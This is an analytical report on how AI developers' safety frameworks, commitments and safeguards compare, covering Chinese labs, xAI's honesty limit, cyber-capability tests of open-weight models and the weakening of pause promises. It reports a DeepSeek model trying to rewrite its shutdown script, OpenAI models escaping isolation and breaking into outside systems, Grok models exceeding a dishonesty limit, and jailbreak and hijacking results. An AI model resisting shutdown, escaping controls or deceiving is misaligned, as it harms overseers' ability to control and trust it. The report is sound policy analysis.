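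| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D− | C− |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

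The three companies that failed overall were American (xAI), Chinese (DeepSeek) and European (Mistral), so a company's home country does not determine its score. Mistral came last even though the European Union has some of the most developed AI safety rules. DeepSeek's score predates its December policy.

Scores can also fall. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause development.

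The laboratory record suggested that later developers would split into a well-prepared group and a poorly prepared one. The scores support this only if Google DeepMind counts as a later developer; its first frontier-class model came nine months after GPT-4. The six companies that score below it range from 0.33 to 1.32, and none has most of the practices. None of the six is an obvious counterpart to the four well-prepared newcomers among the laboratory hosts.

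The institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, so it is not a neutral observer. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators within each field, so the effect of these two on the scores is unknown.

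Disclosure has a larger effect. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little about its practices, and that it has to assume official reports are true. The "current harms" field depends less on disclosure because it includes external safety benchmark results and incident records. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI in that field. If the index gave more weight to results and less to documents, the two Chinese companies would probably be closer to Meta.

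The framework grades are consistent with this. xAI got a D for its published framework, only slightly higher than the D− that Z.ai and Alibaba got without one, partly because the reviewers credited those two companies for having safety teams. The reviewers also found that nobody at xAI had clear authority to enforce its framework, which would explain its low grade.

### Commitments and testing in China

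Counts of company frameworks leave out most of the Chinese record. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the commitments at the Seoul summit itself, but in December 2024 China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance released similar commitments with 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the two texts and found much the same promises. In both, companies promised to look for severe threats by trying to make their models misbehave, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal bodies responsible for security.

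Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety* (October 2025) that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. They also wrote that DeepSeek was missing from a second, slightly expanded round of the Chinese commitments in July 2025. A reader called this highly misleading in a comment under the article, saying that the second round was only a work plan that no company had yet signed, and that DeepSeek and others had reported that same month on how they were carrying out the first round.

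Both accounts could be partly right. A company can report on its safety work without publishing a framework for severe risks, and DeepSeek did not publish one until two years after it signed the Chinese commitments.

Thirteen Chinese companies later signed commitments specifically on the safety of AI agents, according to *AI Safety in China #26* by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation.

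Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. Elmgren and colleagues report that the laboratory ran these tests with software from Britain's AISI. DeepSeek, a leading AI company, now has a policy that refers to the "red lines" in the second version of the Shanghai framework. This is good evidence that safety practices can spread between countries without a treaty, although DeepSeek's policy came 17 months after the first Shanghai framework.

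The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, has tested models since April 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes its July 2025 results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu:

| CAICT's rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

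The tests were hard enough that some models did badly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, which probably describes the same tests, reports that most of the coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. But CAICT kept most of its results anonymous, so customers cannot avoid the two high-risk models and other developers feel little public pressure. Companies also choose whether to register for the tests. CAICT planned to run a new round in June and July 2026, then publish results and issue certificates.

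Outside monitoring has become more regular. On 14 July, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced the 2026 edition of the organisation's *State of AI Safety in China* report. Five days later, Concordia launched a new version of its platform for monitoring the risks of frontier models. In August it warned that its risk measures had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Concordia can also embarrass individual companies by publishing findings about their models. About a week before DeepSeek published its policy, Concordia reported that a DeepSeek model had tried in tests to rewrite the script for shutting it down. The timing does not prove that the report caused the policy, since a company would probably need more than a week to write and approve 12 pages of rules.

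Two other Chinese companies changed how they released models in 2026. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October, Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

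Neither step required a published framework. Each was a decision about a single model, and the company could decide differently about the next one without breaking a written rule.

### Do state rules replace company frameworks?

One defence of Chinese companies is that they have less reason to publish their own rules because they answer to regulators. The Future of Life Institute takes this argument seriously and gave its reviewers a summary of the Chinese system. National rules require companies to register algorithms, assess security before launching a service and label AI-generated content. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover. Technical standards are formally voluntary, but regulators consult them when judging whether a company has obeyed the law, and companies often begin following drafts before they take effect.

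If this is right, a search for voluntary documents favours American companies, because a Chinese company might take a precaution that its regulator expects and never mention it in public.

Chinese rules mostly address dangers other than frontier AI risks. The institute found no binding national rule or standard that explicitly covers these risks or specifies how companies should assess them. A Shenzhen regulation requires advance assessment of high-risk uses, but it does not apply to the models of DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, which are based elsewhere. A draft Shanghai standard includes assistance with biological and chemical weapons among the dangers of large models, but the evaluation it requires covers only cyberattacks.

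Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around China's main AI conference, supports the reply. It found that the authorities still concentrated on information security and on whether AI-generated content follows state rules. Leading Chinese developers generally treated safety as a matter of compliance. One of the index's reviewers called this approach "complete passivity". A company that does only what the rules require has little reason to test whether its models could help someone make bioweapons if the rules do not mention that risk.

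Some of the people Asia Society spoke to said that American restrictions on chip sales leave Chinese developers with too little computing power for safety tests. A shortage of computing power might explain why their published tests are limited, but it does not explain the lack of a safety framework, because writing one takes almost no computing power.

The reply is weaker now than it was in mid-2026 because official guidance is catching up with the risks. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that in April China's industry ministry and nine other bodies issued rules requiring companies to set up AI ethics committees to review projects. In July, Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) described a state-led benchmark, though its stated concerns included data leaks and false answers. *AI Safety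 Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, goes further, warning in its preface that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that people may fail to foresee or control where this leads.

The TC260 framework is only guidance, and the committee has revised it every year since 2024. But DeepSeek's policy covers several of the same dangers. The next few months should show whether Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot adopt similar policies. If they do so before any law requires it, it will be hard to argue that Chinese companies only follow state rules.

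### Which practices spread first

METR compared the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published as of December 2025 and found that some elements appear in all of them, while others are missing from almost half.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
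| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that trigger new precautions | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that aims to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The elements that every company includes leave it the most freedom. A company can promise oversight or future updates without saying what would make it delay a product. Fewer companies include thresholds, schedules and halting conditions, which outsiders can check. Companies adopt thorough testing last, perhaps because it costs more and is more likely to reveal a reason not to release a model.

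The frameworks cover misuse more often than accidents, contrary to the prediction that precautions against accidents would spread first. All twelve address some form of deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or weapons. Only five explicitly address loss of control, misaligned goals or models acting autonomously, even counting Microsoft's category of "advanced autonomy". In May 2026, Concordia's newsletter reported that, in practice, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not. So far, the order in AI has been the reverse of that in laboratories, as Anthropic's early emphasis on misuse and theft suggested it might be.

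DeepSeek's policy covers both kinds of danger, which may be a sign that later frameworks will be broader than the first twelve. Google DeepMind has also added misalignment to its framework, and Meta has added provisions on loss of control.

Several practices have hardly spread at all. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Only Anthropic had published both its model's standing instructions and a description of how the model should behave. The reviewers found that almost no company had an independent review of its safety tests. They also found no trials on the current leading models that measured how much a model helps people do something dangerous. (Google DeepMind had preliminary results from a laboratory trial, but these appeared in a report on an earlier Gemini model.)

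Testing by outsiders is more common, but it is still concentrated in a few companies. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, all American or American-owned. Even at OpenAI, staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testing finished. Later developers therefore have few complete examples of independent review to copy, and no example of a company that regularly has outsiders test a model before its own staff use it.

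## Do later developers' safeguards work in practice?

Later developers' safeguards now stop many openly malicious requests, but they often fail when a dangerous task looks like ordinary technical work. In July 2026 neither of the two leading Chinese open-weight models refused when government testers had them develop cyberattacks. The American developer xAI had a different problem in 2025, when it released two models that exceeded its own published limit on dishonesty.

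### Kimi K3's cyberattack tests

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Britain's AISI and the US government's CAISI tested the model together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

They tested the model on the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI had already used on earlier models. They also gave it 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and it had to turn each flaw into a working attack. The most serious result of such an attack is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

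| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed | – | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| Score on the browser flaws | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best closed models. It completed one attack in the simulation, and UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. A real network would usually be harder to attack, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker.

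Ten attempts are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A model that succeeded 30 per cent of the time would complete one attack or none in about 15 per cent of sets of ten attempts.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting either kind of task. Its limited skill was what kept it from doing more.

The comparison with American models covers only ability. The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as filters, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. Customers get versions with those safeguards on, so the scores don't show how often a customer could get the same help or how well the American safeguards work.

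*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat, since Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution. But GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August, scored 54.4 per cent on the browser flaws, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, which is a large gap for models released a month apart, although different testers may run the test differently. Epoch AI also used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on Firefox.

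### Tests with the safeguards left on

In September 2025 CAISI also compared three DeepSeek models with four leading American ones. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the DeepSeek models were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking. Hijacking means planting instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model answers it when it would normally refuse.

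The next published evaluation of a Chinese model, CAISI's December 2025 report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, covered the model's abilities and political censorship but not whether it refused harmful requests.

In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, the most detailed so far, CAISI also tested the safeguards of other Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. It ran the American models with their public safeguards and GLM-5.2 without any added filters, as it would run on a user's own computers.

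| Test | GLM-5.2's result |
|---|---|
| 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose | Refused most, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks |
| 10 tasks from the browser-flaw test | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often than American models, but less often than other Chinese ones |
| Publicly known hijacking attacks | None succeeded |
| Hijacking attacks tailored to the model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones |

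The first two results are compatible because the browser tasks didn't state a malicious purpose. Security staff do similar work to find out how serious a flaw is, so a model that always refused would be less useful to defenders. But an attacker can leave out the purpose too. CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with cyberattacks when the user doesn't mention a malicious aim.

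The biology result also needs some caution, because CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A confident wrong answer therefore counts against a model as much as a useful one.

GLM-5.2 was more robust than other Chinese models of its time, so a later developer can build better safeguards than its peers. This result does not show that DeepSeek's safeguards had improved since September 2025. CAISI also did not test Z.ai's online service, where the company could add its own filters.

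### Why safeguards protect less once the weights are public

Besides training a model to refuse, a company that hosts it can screen requests and answers, watch for suspicious patterns across many conversations and close a customer's account. If someone finds a new jailbreak, the company can change its filters for every customer at once.

None of this applies to people who have downloaded the weights, and they can keep an old copy after the developer fixes a weakness. Only the model's trained refusals remain, and there are methods for removing them. CAISI did not remove the refusals from any model it tested, so it describes its findings on GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

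This is why the short capability lag in cyber worries AISI, which warned that today's frontier cyber capabilities "may become accessible without the same safeguards" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

A durable safeguard would have to survive retraining by someone with the model's weights and plenty of time. The trained refusals of leading open-weight models do not meet that standard. In July 2026, CAISI still wrote that users who run such models themselves can get around the safeguards, no matter how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks.

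Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3's most sensitive attack features to vetted security partners, eWeek reports. Vetting works on a hosted service, but people can download the published weights without being vetted. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks, which gave defenders a little time but did nothing to stop people from removing the model's refusals.

Moonshot's removal of cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro is more promising in principle, because retraining can easily restore an ability that a model has learned to suppress but has to teach one that it never learned. Yet AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro's cyber skills comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5. Removing the material may have kept the model from being even more capable. One likely reason it is still so skilled is that developers want their models to write and repair software, which draws on the same knowledge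 as attacking it.

### Have later developers made progress?

CAISI's evaluations cover a few models at a time, while Concordia AI's monitoring platform began with models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform tests models for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Each model gets one score for its dangerous capabilities, another for its safety, and a risk index. Because the platform runs the same tests on every model, its results are easier to compare than the companies' own reports.

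The first edition, for the third quarter of 2025, found record risks in all four fields. Over the previous year, the highest risk index had risen by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control.

However, developers differed widely. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk. The cyberattack, biology and chemistry indexes for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose early and then fell. The biology index for Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply, and the risk of loss of control from xAI's Grok models increased greatly.

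Many safeguards were still poor. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15 per cent of the models refused more than 80 per cent of the time, and 35 per cent refused less than 20 per cent of the time. In a test with 31 jailbreaking methods, only the Claude and GPT models consistently scored above 80 out of 100.

By the first quarter of 2026, Concordia had found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This finding, the falling indexes of three Chinese developers and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking show that later developers have made some progress. It is mainly in refusing harmful requests, with much less sign of progress in how models behave when nobody is asking for anything harmful.

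Better safeguards do not necessarily mean less risk. In August 2026, after relaunching the platform, Concordia AI reported that its risk indexes had risen severalfold. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen while refusals improve. Suppose an older model agrees to 60 per cent of harmful requests and can carry out 10 per cent of those it accepts, so that 6 per cent of all requests succeed. A newer model agrees to only 30 per cent but can carry out 60 per cent of them, so 18 per cent succeed. The newer model refuses far more often and is still three times as dangerous. (The relaunch may also have changed how Concordia calculates the index, which would make the old and new figures hard to compare.)

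### Did xAI keep to its own honesty limit?

Most safety frameworks are too vague for outsiders to check, but xAI (2025) set a numerical limit in the framework it published on 20 August 2025. It would deploy a system only if the system's dishonesty rate on MASK, a test that Concordia also uses, was below 50%.

MASK has 1,000 questions, and the test works in three steps:

1. The tester puts the model in a situation where lying would be to its advantage and records its answer.
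2. The tester asks separately what the model believes.
3. The tester compares the two.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) defines the dishonesty rate as the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Questions on which it has no consistent belief count as not dishonest. A model that had consistent beliefs on 800 of 1,000 questions and contradicted 430 of them would therefore score 43 per cent, although it lied on 54 per cent of the questions where the test could detect a lie (430 ÷ 800).

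xAI published these rates in its model cards, the safety reports that accompany its models:

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
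| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 46% | Yes |

xAI probably knew Grok 4's score when it chose the limit, because the card and the framework carry the same date. It had released the model in July without a safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out at the time.

xAI released the first model over the limit six days later. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the model was more dishonest than Grok 4 but never mentions the limit. The company was not seriously concerned, because it had designed the model for coding and did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant. But the framework has no exception for coding models, and the card notes that people could use this one for general chat.

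Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that the risk of losing control may be greater with a coding agent, since it acts as well as talks. This is a good reply to xAI's reasoning. (Gallagher also mistakes Grok 4.1's 49 per cent for an honesty rate, when it is the rate of dishonesty.)

Grok 4 Fast exceeded the limit only when it answered without reasoning first. In its August framework, xAI had also said that it instructs its models not to deceive users. But xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the model's standing instructions did not explicitly tell it to avoid deception. Adding a few sentences about honesty cut the rate from 47 to 21 per cent with reasoning, and from 63 to 54 per cent, still above the limit, without it. xAI thus knew of a simple improvement but left it to its customers to apply.

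Grok 4.1 passed with a score of 49 per cent, one point below the limit. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, so the result does not establish that the model's true rate was below 50 per cent. A limit with a safety margin would have required a lower score.

Two of the four models in the table therefore exceeded xAI's limit in at least one mode. Outsiders know this only because xAI published the scores. DeepSeek and Mistral had no comparable limit, so counting broken promises would make them look better than xAI, which disclosed more.

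The limit was also weak, because a system could lie on 49 per cent of MASK's questions and still pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model.

xAI's figures on refusals had a flaw of their own. Its early cards showed Grok models answering almost no harmful requests in tests that were supposed to cover six languages. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company disclosed that it had tested only the English requests. With all the languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 5 to 7 per cent. Microsoft's *Grok 4* page gives an outside view: Microsoft's own tests found Grok 4 less aligned than other models it offered, with lower scores on safety and jailbreaking.

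xAI (2025) kept the honesty limit when it revised its framework in December, and its next results were mixed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, reports a dishonesty rate of 27 per cent on a modified version of MASK, well under the limit. But the model went along with 30 per cent of harmful tasks in a test of AI agents, compared with 14 per cent for Grok 4. Hijacking attacks succeeded 33 per cent of the time, up from 2 per cent.

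In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) dropped the numerical limit and no longer mentions MASK. The company now decides whether to release a model by judging the evidence as a whole. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists a test called MASK-Rectified, so the company still measures honesty. But the framework no longer includes a number that outsiders could use to tell when a model is too dishonest to release.

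## Do the leading AI developers keep their own commitments?

The leading AI developers have kept many of their safety commitments, but they have loosened the most demanding one, which was to stop if they could not make a model safe enough. Any comparison with later developers has to account for this. Suppose a leading developer has ten safety practices and a later one has four. If the leading developer drops three, the gap shrinks from six to three, even though the later developer has not improved.

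### Weaker promises to pause

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer. The May 2025 version specified that if a model in training became capable enough to need stronger protection against theft, the company would pause until it had that protection. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this rule with promises that depend on what its competitors do.

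OpenAI (2023) set a limit on the risk that remained after safeguards. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's revised rules allowed it to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records the positions of Google DeepMind and Meta as of December 2025. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found that Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally.

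| Company | Earlier promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "We will pause training" until the required security is in place (May 2025) | It promises to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | It will release a model only if the remaining risk is medium or lower (December 2023) | It may accept weaker safeguards if a rival has gone ahead without comparable ones (April 2025) |
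| Google DeepMind | It has conditions for halting both release and development (December 2025) | Its promise to pause alone is weaker or gone (July 2026) |
| Meta | "We will stop development" if it cannot reduce a critical risk (December 2025) | Its promise to pause alone is weaker or gone (July 2026) |

The evidence is firmer for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose old and new rules can be compared directly, than for Google DeepMind and Meta, where it depends on the institute's judgement. OpenAI's change is also smaller than it looks, because "medium" and "critical" come from different scales. The old scale rated the risk left after safeguards, while the new one rates what a model can do. In December 2025, OpenAI's framework still had conditions for halting development.

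Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models. For now, that means models that could make two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, happen in one year.

1. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.
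2. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained that risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

In other situations, according to the July 2026 version, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing". A company can keep that promise without ever pausing.

### What happens when a rival skips the safeguards?

Even before the rewrite, a footnote in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The reasoning was that Anthropic's own model would then add little to the total risk. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

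OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a stricter version. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only after confirming that a rival has developed or released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must also admit publicly that it is relaxing them, judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

An example with invented numbers shows how these clauses work when a follower is months behind. A leader's model reaches a dangerous capability in month 0, but the leader needs until month 9 to finish its safeguards. A follower with poor safeguards reaches the same capability in month 4.

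| Rule | When the leader could go ahead without the full safeguards |
|---|---|
| Unconditional promise to pause | Never; it waits until month 9 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | From month 4, if it meets the other conditions |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Once the follower is about to catch up, perhaps month 3 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Once it no longer believes it has a significant lead, perhaps month 3 |

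Anthropic's current promise might not delay the model at all. The first situation would never apply if the company lacked clear evidence in month 0 that its competitors were far behind. The second would not apply either, because one competitor has poor safeguards. One such competitor close behind is therefore enough to release Anthropic from both promises. The company does plan to keep at least its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do, so the change matters most for future capabilities.

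These clauses also treat two models as equally dangerous once both have crossed the same threshold, even though a follower has usually matched the leader's older model rather than its latest one. Kimi K3, for example, was much less capable at cyberattacks than the best closed models, so its poor safeguards would have been a weak reason to relax the safeguards on those models.

If several developers judge their own releases against their rivals', each can cite the others to justify weaker safeguards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would limit this decline, but if the rival is a follower with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could keep the promise with only slightly stronger ones.

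### Are the reasons for loosening good ones?

Anthropic's main reason is that a careful developer that pauses alone lets the least careful developers set the pace and loses its ability to do safety research. This is plausible for a long pause but weaker for a short one, since a leader six months ahead can stop for three and still be in front. Anthropic also acknowledged in February 2026 that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". If it had, the footnote would already have allowed the company to respond without a new policy.

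OpenAI has since tested the argument by pausing unilaterally. On 7 August 2026, it could not rule out that its forthcoming model, Astra, had critical cyber capabilities, and it paused some of its work, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). Eleven days later, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

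An accident had added to the concern. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that during cyber tests with reduced safeguards, the company's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and, without being told to, into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the critical threshold for cyber and described stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September, five weeks after the first warning. The company says the pause hurt it competitively. A leader can evidently withstand a brief pause, but this case doesn't show whether it could withstand one of six months.

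Anthropic's second reason is that its early thresholds were hard to apply. It expected to know when a model had crossed one, but tests often left this unclear. When it was unsure, it introduced the stricter safeguards anyway. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, on a different danger: "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic gave in to this pressure. But a rule that heavily penalizes an honest test result can damage the testing, and this is the better argument for rewriting the policy. It supports clearer thresholds or independent judges more than it supports dropping the promise to pause.

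Anthropic also cites a political climate that favours competitiveness over safety, and says that no company could achieve some of the protections alone. If so, keeping the promise would have meant stopping indefinitely. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. Openly withdrawing a promise is more honest than quietly making it meaningless, but it does not protect the public any better.

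Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute call the changes a "moving goalpost" and say they have "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They want Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore their promises to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic cannot. This is a real harm when later developers look to the pioneers for an example. But "across the board" is an overstatement, because other parts of the frameworks became stronger.

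### Disputes over compliance

Companies also disagree with outsiders about whether they have followed rules still in force. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors company safety policies, describes two cases from February 2026.

OpenAI classified its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. Under its framework, this should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. But it argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the rule covered only models that could also act autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Adler and another outside analyst concluded that the wording was clear.

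Google released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations after any "material increase in performance". It first relied on its evaluations of the older model, then said it had run further tests but did not publish them at the time. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new safety report. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on the new model.

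In both cases the company decided what its own rule meant, and no independent body could settle the question before release, though neither case proves a clear breach.

Anthropic reported its own lapses in 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter interval led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered the threat from sophisticated insiders. Both changes had technical reasons, but they also made the rules easier to keep.

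Anthropic has also kept more demanding promises. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to reporting on the risk of sabotage by any clearly more capable model, and it published such a report for Opus 4.6.

### What the leaders strengthened

The leading developers began to test, monitor and explain more while loosening their promises to stop. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, an outside expert must review a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals' models are already dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve.

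Later revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April 2026, the trust gained the power to approve outside reviewers. All staff with regular clearance had been entitled to see completely unredacted reports, but in July Anthropic reduced that guarantee to at least 200 people.

OpenAI's additions include new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes tighter security for research and wider monitoring of models' written reasoning. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). The long-term aim, which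 OpenAI describes as an aspiration, is a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those in aviation and nuclear power.

The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with the broadest testing of the nine companies it graded. It also notes that Google DeepMind's framework now covers models used only inside the company, and that Meta explains threats in more detail and pays people who find flaws related to catastrophic risks.

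### Support for a joint pause

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that this support depends on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopping at once under identical, verifiable terms. No company promised to pause first, and nobody defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

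After OpenAI's own pause in August, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

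*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. One measure of progress would be perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Perplexity could show when a model needs scrutiny, but not whether people can monitor it well enough for development to continue. OpenAI has not specified the first limit or the evidence needed to pass it.

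Because the capability lag is short, who joins a pause matters as much as these details. If the American leaders paused for six months while a developer four months behind kept working, that developer would probably overtake them. A joint pause longer than the lag would therefore have to include the nearest followers.

### Upward and downward pressure

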